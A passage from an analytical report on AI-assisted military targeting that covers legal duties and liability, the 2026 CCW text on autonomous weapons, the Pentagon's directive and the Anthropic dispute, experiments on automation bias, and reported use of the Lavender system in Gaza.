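The duty to do everything feasible can also favour using the software. Wolf points out that a decision-support system does not inherently make more false nominations than people do, and he treats the choice between methods as itself a precaution. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. If analysts wrongly nominated one vehicle in five and tested software wrongly nominated one in ten, at no greater cost, a force that had the software but did not use it could hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

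Sari goes further and argues that a force could lawfully delegate all four parts of verification to a machine if human review would take so long that the military advantage practically disappeared. The machine would have to verify targets to the required level of certainty, and the military benefit would have to outweigh any likely harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, the law requires human involvement where people can feasibly do some of the work more reliably than the machine.

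This is a good argument for using accurate software to recognise launchers, and for letting it block strikes on people's behalf. It is a weaker argument for removing the approver, because it compares a machine alone with a person alone. The relevant alternative is an officer who has the machine's result and another source. A force that wants to drop the officer's check would need to show that, in conditions like those of the attack, the check adds too little to justify the delay.

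### Criminal responsibility for a wrong score

If the commander approves the strike and the vehicle turns out to be a water tanker with a family beside it, someone may have broken the rules on precautions without committing a war crime. To convict an individual of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty state of mind. States are responsible for unlawful acts by their armed forces and may owe compensation.

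The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch any attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. In its *Ntaganda* judgment, which Sari cites, the court defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". That description fits the commander who signs. But the statute allows a mistake of fact as a defence if the accused therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge, and this commander believed the vehicle was a launcher. An approver who relied in good faith on a wrong score has therefore probably committed no war crime, even if a more careful officer would have caught the error.

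The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence could not. An officer who knows that nearly three in four names on the loose list are wrong, and signs them all without checking, could not plausibly say she believed each man was a fighter, and she might well be guilty under that standard. Prosecution would be harder at the ICC, because its statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Prosecutors could argue that after a hundred such signatures she knew civilians would be among the targets, but it is uncertain whether judges would accept knowledge of an error rate as intent to attack civilians.

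Convicting her superiors in her place is also difficult. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but if the officer made an honest mistake, there was no crime to prevent. A general who knew the error rate and ordered officers to sign anyway could be liable for his own conduct. A developer who concealed the test results could also be liable in principle, if prosecutors could prove that he knew he was helping somebody commit a crime.

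Ordinary military law can cover carelessness that falls short of a war crime, through offences such as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide. This matters particularly for American and Israeli officers, whose states have not joined the ICC, although the court can claim jurisdiction over crimes on the territory of its members. In any of these courts, the case would depend on what the officer knew about the system and what she did to check its result. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that complex software makes it harder to trace what information was available and what people ignored. If the force recorded only the score and the signature, judges would have little basis for deciding whether the officer relied on the score in good faith or didn't care whether it was right.

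## How rules on autonomous weapons treat systems with human approval

None of these legal duties depends on the kind of software an officer uses. For more than a decade, states have also discussed special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

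In 2026 the members agreed to describe the weapons such rules would cover as those that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. If the drone watching the vehicle beside the building cannot fire until an officer approves, the rules probably would not cover it, because her approval is a human intervention. This is true even though software found the vehicle, scored it at 0.94 and put it on her screen.

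### The text of September 2026

The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on the text for three years. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument, so the text is not binding. The official adoption date is Friday, 4 September 2026, but the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock that evening and the talks ended early on Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

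An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Pentagon's definition includes only "select and engage". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported fears that adding "identify" would narrow the scope. If a weapon must do all three by itself to be covered, a state could argue that the definition excludes a weapon that selects and engages a target after a person identifies it.

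In den Bosch addressed some of these worries just before the adoption, in a statement recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the description depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered wording based on purpose and rejected it.

He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears to distinguish systems that do not count as autonomous. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, it still counts as autonomous.

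### When an operator approves every nomination

Whether rules on autonomous weapons cover a system with human approval depends on what the machine could do without the person and exactly what the person approved.

| Arrangement | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drone cannot fire until an officer approves this vehicle | Probably not | A person intervenes before each attack |
| The same drone also has an automatic mode, which is switched off | Probably | It is capable of attacking without her |
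| An officer approves "launchers in this district" and the drone picks the vehicles | Yes | The machine chooses within a class |
| An officer picks out a column of five vehicles and the drone attacks them in its own order | Probably not | People determined the group |
| Software lists forty vehicles and an officer approves the whole list | Disputable | She approved the group, but software put it together |

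Judging a system by its capability closes part of the gap. The Patriot missile system would probably fall under the rules because it has an auto-fire mode, even while its crew approve every shot. To stay outside the rules, a manufacturer would have to leave that mode out. In den Bosch's statement does not settle whether a drone is already capable of attacking alone when its approval step is a single software setting that an engineer could remove in an afternoon. One state may say that it is, and another that it becomes capable only after the change.

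Critics of mass approval could use the words "themselves determined" to challenge the approval of the list of forty vehicles. An officer who signs a list written by software has permitted the attacks, but it is hard to say that she determined the group. I doubt many governments would accept this reading, because In den Bosch was distinguishing a known formation from a general class, not discussing how carefully anyone reads a list.

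The text would not treat the drone that needs a click for each vehicle as autonomous, even if the officer clicks within three seconds and has never refused a nomination. Blanchard and Bruun's warning about operators who passively approve whatever a system recommends therefore applies to a weapon outside the text's definition. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether anyone had clicked. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

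There are good reasons to limit the rules to weapons that act without human intervention. A treaty covering every program that influences targeting would extend to maps, databases and spreadsheets, and few armed forces would accept it. Also, when a person approves each strike, the law of war already binds that person.

Strict rules for autonomous weapons make it more attractive to add a human approval step, even if it is only a click. If states agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants, a force could still let software choose a person to attack and have an officer press a button to approve it. How much this protects the person would depend on how carefully the officer checks the software's choice, and rules written only for autonomous weapons would not set any standard for that check.

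### What "judgement and control" requires

The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that the weapons it does cover are used lawfully, as In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Delegations had argued about when people must exercise this judgement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether people must be involved while the system selects and engages a target, or may exercise judgement indirectly, before it does so.

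The draft that the group took into its last session leaned towards allowing judgement beforehand. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, the draft's components of human control and judgement included:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements;
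- assurance that only a person can change the targets or the mission's parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

None of these limits requires approval of individual targets. They resemble the limits an officer accepts when switching a ship's gun to automatic, and an operator who opens a small kill box for ten minutes could satisfy them. A system in which an operator must click to approve each target falls outside the text, so it would not have to satisfy any of them. Its operators could approve four hundred vehicles a day as targets across a whole country, with no limit on area or number.

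The final wording may also be weaker than "human control" suggests. Human Rights Watch asked states to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the transcripts, In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate later speak of "control and human judgment", which leaves open who or what exercises the control. Human Rights Watch still reads the adopted report as affirming that both must be human. Türkiye stated for the record that these words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

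The provisions on predictability changed more. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted to keep this requirement, together with testing in realistic and variable conditions. On 3 September, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in the law of war. He tried to keep them in the text by explaining what each required. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version includes none of the four. The final version also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations.

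According to In den Bosch, the remaining requirement is that a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". He had chosen similar wording in the 3 September draft because it is difficult to ensure that somebody actually understands. The difference between what can be understood and what somebody actually understands would matter for a scored target, because a report on the model's calibration makes a score of 0.94 understandable even if the officer has never heard of the report.

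The December 2025 draft also contained a measure on automation bias, which is following a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. *Box IV* (March 2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, treated this bias as a threat to human control. Some version of the measure may well have survived. Armenia's delegate welcomed safeguards on bias in the revised draft of 3 September, and Human Rights Watch does not mention bias among the later deletions.

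The measure would probably do the most good in the systems that the text doesn't cover, though. People are prone to automation bias when they make decisions with a machine's advice. An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon and could stop it may be in that position, but an officer who approves target nominations is in it every day.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Support for a treaty had grown. By September, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, more than half of its membership. In October, according to the ICRC, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch the negotiations.

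The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, wounded soldiers or surrendering soldiers. The other would have limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while. A weapon set to target military buses could hit it after it had returned to civilian use.

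Stop Killer Robots likewise wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. If an officer approves every target a system suggests, the second prohibition could apply, but only if the system counts as an autonomous weapon.

Russia and the United States both accept that people have a role in the use of autonomous weapons, but object to other states defining that role for them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It considers human control important for complying with the law, but would let each state decide what form that control takes. It also argues that these weapons can reduce harm. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States,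 like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and that it sought flexibility in the September text on human judgement.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president says in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that participants settled on "develop" instead, but WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate".

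Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate". Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. The new mandate requires a product, which earlier ones did not clearly do, but members decide by consensus, so any of them can still block a binding instrument.

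The group could use the two years to narrow the gap without regulating every database. It could specify that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person has the information and time to judge the target and the power to refuse it. A force could then no longer avoid the rules merely by adding an approval button. States would find it hard to verify compliance in each other's headquarters, but a government's own lawyers could test a system against the standard before it enters service.

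### The Pentagon's directive and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons whose targets an operator approves. It requires these semi-autonomous weapons, like autonomous ones, to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets and point them out to an operator, provided the operator keeps control over which to attack. The drone and the vehicle fit this description quite well.

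The designers of such a weapon therefore have to test it, give its operators displays they can easily understand, and make sure people are trained to use it. If an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not then attack targets that no operator had selected. These protections are useful, and the convention's text contains nothing comparable for a system outside its scope.

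The directive nevertheless has looser rules for weapons that require human approval. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. A developer can therefore avoid the most demanding check by adding an approval step, even if the operator contributes little.

US officials have defended the vagueness of "appropriate" as deliberate. They argue that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, mission and setting, and that judgement does not require manual control. Flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both a ship's gun and a drone over a town. But the directive does not specify how much time an operator needs, what she must be able to see, how many wrong nominations are acceptable, or whether agreeing with software counts as selecting a target. An officer may therefore have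 "selected" the vehicle whether she studied it for an hour or accepted it in three seconds.

The directive is also limited to weapon systems, as its title indicates. Software that sends a list of targets to a headquarters, which then orders an ordinary aircraft to attack them, may not be part of a weapon system. The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a new law. Sari, writing in 2026, still cites the version of 25 January 2023.

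The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader and expressly includes decision-support software. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It says states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce automation bias. This includes officers who approve nominations. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives nobody the power to check whether an officer received the training.

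### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a contract dispute centered on the same distinction between autonomous weapons and human-approved targeting. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, refused to permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and that suitable safeguards did not yet exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons, which he considered vital, and he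 listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes, and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic went to court after the secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that would keep military contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

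Each side had a serious argument about who should decide. An elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. But a supplier knows where its model fails, and may reasonably decline to sell it for a task the model cannot do safely. OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The passage OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive uses the term "appropriate" judgement and does not list the cases that need human control, that clause may exclude very little.

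Critics object that limits like Anthropic's don't restrict human-approved targeting, and both sides' statements support this. Under either position, a language model could rank the vehicles in a district and an officer could approve them one after another. Amodei's argument about reliability is also a problem for this arrangement, because a model that makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone can safely nominate them only if the officer catches enough of those mistakes. Neither statement offered evidence that officers would catch enough of them.

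## How people decide after seeing a machine's advice

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes, though few have involved soldiers. People can err by following the machine against the evidence (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion).

In air defence, people have both wrongly rejected and wrongly trusted a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. In 2003 Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz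 and Kahn (2023) blame these accidents partly on the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from enemy, and partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An order to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made accidents like the Patriot's more likely.

Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and an officer makes it if she takes "no conflict" on the screen as clearance to strike.

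Anchoring is a more general tendency for people's later judgements to shift towards the first figure or answer they see. An officer who reads a score of 0.94 before she watches the video may be more likely to see a launcher in it. If she judges the video first, she may anchor on her own answer and keep it even if the machine's answer is the correct one.

### Measuring the two errors

In the usual experiment, participants give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. The informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice differ, since people who already agree with the machine have nothing to change. For these cases, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people switch to the machine's answer when the machine is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they are right. A low rate of switching to correct advice suggests algorithm aversion,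 and a low rate of keeping correct answers suggests automation bias.

Suppose an officer decides whether each of 100 vehicles is a launcher, then sees the software's answers and disagrees with 30 of them. The software is right about 20 of these and she is right about 10. She changes her answer to match the software's in 15 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 6 of the 10 where she is right. She now has 19 of the 30 right instead of 10, so the advice has helped her overall, but she has given up a correct answer six times. She made this mistake on 6% of all the vehicles, or in 60% of the cases where she could have made it. Published studies use both kinds of percentage, which makes them hard to compare.

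When people see the advice together with the picture, they give no earlier answer to compare with their final one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore uses a control group that decides without AI. The share of this group that disagrees with the AI on a case shows how many answers the advice could change. The difference between this group's answers and those of people who saw the advice measures how much it did change them. Experimenters can test for anchoring by comparing people who see the advice at once with people who have to answer first.

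### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022 and were all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

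In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. It gives rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, about double the raw percentages, as expected if the advice was wrong in about half the trials.

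| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a modelled share of trials where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "well tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

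Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them readier to accept correct advice. The counts make this doubtful. The cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 trials, but if the AI was right about half the time, only about 258 trials contained correct advice. That would mean they refused almost nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The 229 probably include many trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from other reasons for keeping a first answer, such as confidence in it. The study is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

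The last two rows of the table come closest to the situation of an officer reading a score. The experimenters told participants either that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was still being tested and trained for them. With the "well tested" label, the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often. The label made almost no difference to the matched public. It hardly mattered to the cadets whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

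Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets base their trust on good reasons. Testing is a good reason to trust a system, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the label. One sentence about testing still made the cadets much more willing to change their minds. A force that tells its officers that a targeting system is well tested should expect a similar effect, even if the system was tested in a desert and the officers are using it in a forest.

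The label described the adviser in general and would be the same for every aircraft, whereas a confidence score of 0.94 applies to one vehicle. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether cadets would treat a score of 0.94 differently from one of 0.61.

It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They may have needed the advice less, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to chance. The difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar, and only 45% of those invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The paper's summary tables also give higher overall rates of changed answers (14% for cadets and 23% for the public)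 than its text (6.5% and 11.6%) without explaining why, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 members of the public came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults, in which Horowitz and Kahn studied how much people's background in AI affects their response to its advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

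The pattern fits this explanation but does not establish it. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right, and these percentages count good and bad changes together. The most knowledgeable people may have avoided wrong advice or ignored good advice. If the explanation is right, a short briefing on AI could leave officers more confident without making them more careful. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone.

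In this larger sample, the "well tested" label did raise the rate of changed answers after AI advice, but only by about 1.7 percentage points. People changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the machine, so they seem to have given an algorithm more credit than a person when neither was proven.

### Simulated strikes with random advice

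Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference to a machine. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, and each picture had a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian ally. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

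The robot had no information and disagreed at random in half the rounds. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Following the robot lowered accuracy because a machine that objects at random to someone who is right 72% of the time is wrong in about 72% of its objections. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless.

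When the robot agreed with participants and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the robot agreed or disagreed at random. Similarly, an officer who thinks she sees a launcher and then reads a score of 0.94 may feel that somebody has checked her judgement, although the software may have made the same mistake from the same video.

The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants reversed their answers almost as often for a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box (65.1%) as for a talking humanoid (67.9%). This overtrust therefore does not depend on the machine looking or behaving like a person, and targeting software usually does neither.

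The reversal rates of 58% and 67% are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8%. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the cadets' figure includes trials in which their first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. The tasks also differed, since the cadets could look at the aircraft and the guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture seen for less than a second. Holbrook's participants who kept their answer despite the robot's objection had been surer of it from the start. This suggests that people defer most when they have nothing else to rely on. An officer who can turn a second camera on the vehicle is more like the cadets, while one who has only a blurred video and a score is more like Holbrook's participants.

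Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. They recruited participants at a university and online, and they call for further tests with soldiers and police.

### When the screen displays a number

Few experiments have tested confidence scores themselves. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers on how AI systems communicate confidence, one of which used numerical scores.

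In medicine, the confidence an AI displays can strongly influence its users. *AISIM*, a study of an AI diagnostic tool, found that the odds of users agreeing with the AI were 2.9 times as high when it displayed high confidence as when it displayed low confidence. If half of users agreed at low confidence, for example, about three quarters would agree at high confidence. Easier images may explain some of the difference, since both the AI and the user were likely to be right about them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were also surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

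Agreeing more with higher scores is sensible if the scores are calibrated. But if the launcher is under netting and the detector still gives a score of 0.94, the same habit makes the officer more likely to accept a mistake.

Face-matching experiments are closer to targeting, because participants judge whether two photographs show the same person, as an analyst must when software identifies someone as a named man. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 people advice from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. They told participants that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. When the AI was right, participants did slightly worse if they believed its accuracy was 70% than if they believed it was 95%. It is less clear whether the lower figure helped them reject the AI's mistakes. A stated accuracy rate,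 like the "well tested" label, describes the whole system, and it can change how people use the same advice.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews three other face-matching experiments that displayed a similarity score for each pair of faces. The scores did not reduce reliance on wrong advice in any of them. In one experiment, they improved performance marginally, but only when the advice was correct.

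These similarity scores are easy to mistake for confidence scores. In Kokje and colleagues' own experiments, software measures the distance between two faces on a scale from 0 to 1, and the screen shows one minus that distance as a percentage. The software treats any distance above 0.40 as a mismatch, so it labels a pair with 59% similarity "different people". Someone who reads 59% as the probability of a match would think the two photographs probably showed the same man.

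### Seeing the advice before or after judging

In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people were about as accurate overall when they had to request an AI's advice as when it always appeared. The experiment tested one version of the idea that people decide better if they see advice later, since advice can act as an anchor. The 80 participants judged faces with help from an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. In some blocks the advice appeared with the faces, and in others participants had to request it, which they did in about 27% of trials. Making advice optional led to more errors when the AI was right, because those who did not ask missed the benefit, and fewer errors when it was wrong. Participants tended to follow advice more when they had asked for it.

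Requiring people to answer before they see the advice is a stronger measure. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. It also points out that people may become committed to their first answer and fail to revise it when the advice is good. The experiment gives some support for hiding a score until the officer has recorded her own judgement, although choosing a teaching method is very different from identifying a launcher. It also suggests that the West Point results may make sign-off look more reliable than it is, because every cadet answered before seeing advice, whereas an officer often sees the vehicle and its score together.

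### From experiments to officers under fire

None of these experiments tested trained officers in combat. The cadets come closest, and their results show that some future officers will give up a correct answer because a machine disagrees, even when they could have checked it. The results also show that this can be fairly uncommon when people understand the task and can see the evidence.

The cadets could compare a wing with a drawing, but an officer has no similar reference for deciding whether a man who changes phones often is a fighter. An officer who cannot check the answer may defer as often as Holbrook's participants did. It would therefore be wrong to apply the cadets' 8.3% to the 490 wrong names on the stricter list in the earlier example and conclude that officers would approve only about 41 of them.

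Time pressure probably makes people defer more to a machine. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports this effect. However, relying on a machine can be the right choice. The paper's figures imply that, across about 10,000 trials, accuracy rose from about 65% for first decisions to 79% for final ones. An officer with ten seconds to decide might do worse by ignoring good software than by trusting it, but the time limit becomes dangerous if the software is wrong and she can't check it in time.

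Experience may protect officers from wrong machine advice less than one would hope. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the esophagus, reports that 16.4% of decisions changed for the worse after wrong AI advice, with no statistically significant difference by expertise. Like the officers, the doctors were working in their own field, but they were not in combat.

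Reliable software can make people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first completed a round with feedback where all the AI's advice was right. They then relied on the advice more and made more errors when it was wrong. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes a related "automation conundrum" in which the better the automation is, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they need to. About half the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong. An officer whose software is right 95 times in 100 would have far less reason to expect a mistake, so she might miss a larger share of the mistakes that occur.

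People may be more sceptical of a machine's advice when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on a military dilemma, participants often doubted that a machine could judge right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said that they had followed the robot blindly, but people's explanations are a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them. But a score of 0.94 does not look like moral advice. An officer who would never let a machine decide whether a strike is worth four civilian deaths might readily accept its classification of a vehicle as a launcher, even though the military advantage she weighs against those deaths depends on that classification.

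The experiments also leave out the chain of command, since participants worked alone with no superior waiting for an answer or counting refusals. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation instructs staff, through standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not from the officer's own bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such a test could give officers a daily quota of approvals and measure how many wrong nominations they still refuse.

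## Reported use in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza they worked under pressure from their superiors, a factor that laboratory experiments leave out. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" one of them said in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of software that marked people for attack.

Armed forces disclose little about how their staff review the targets a machine nominates, so most of the public evidence comes from journalists, unnamed officers and organisations that count civilian deaths. Its quality varies between the three wars. Officers who served in the Gaza war have described how long they spent on each name. For Somalia, outsiders have counts of strikes and deaths but do not know which strikes involved the software. For Iran, they have a total for the first day of bombing and a good deal of reporting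 on one missile that hit a school.

### Lavender and the people it marked

+972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The officers described a program called Lavender. It learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100, and a high rating made someone a potential target. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

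The military needed such a list because its policy had changed. In earlier wars, the officers said, it bombed private homes only to kill senior commanders, and staff assembled each case by hand, with evidence of the man's role, his address and the times he was at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever his rank. Staff could prepare a few dozen such cases by hand, but not tens of thousands.

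Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how the program probably learned. In February 2023 an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which engineers label some people as militants, leave everyone else unlabelled, and have the program look for unlabelled people who resemble the labelled ones. Human Rights Watch objects that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too harsh a verdict on the method, which can work if somebody checks the results. But such data contains no confirmed civilians, so engineers cannot use it to measure how often the program marks civilians as militants. To measure that, somebody has to investigate a sample of the people it marks.

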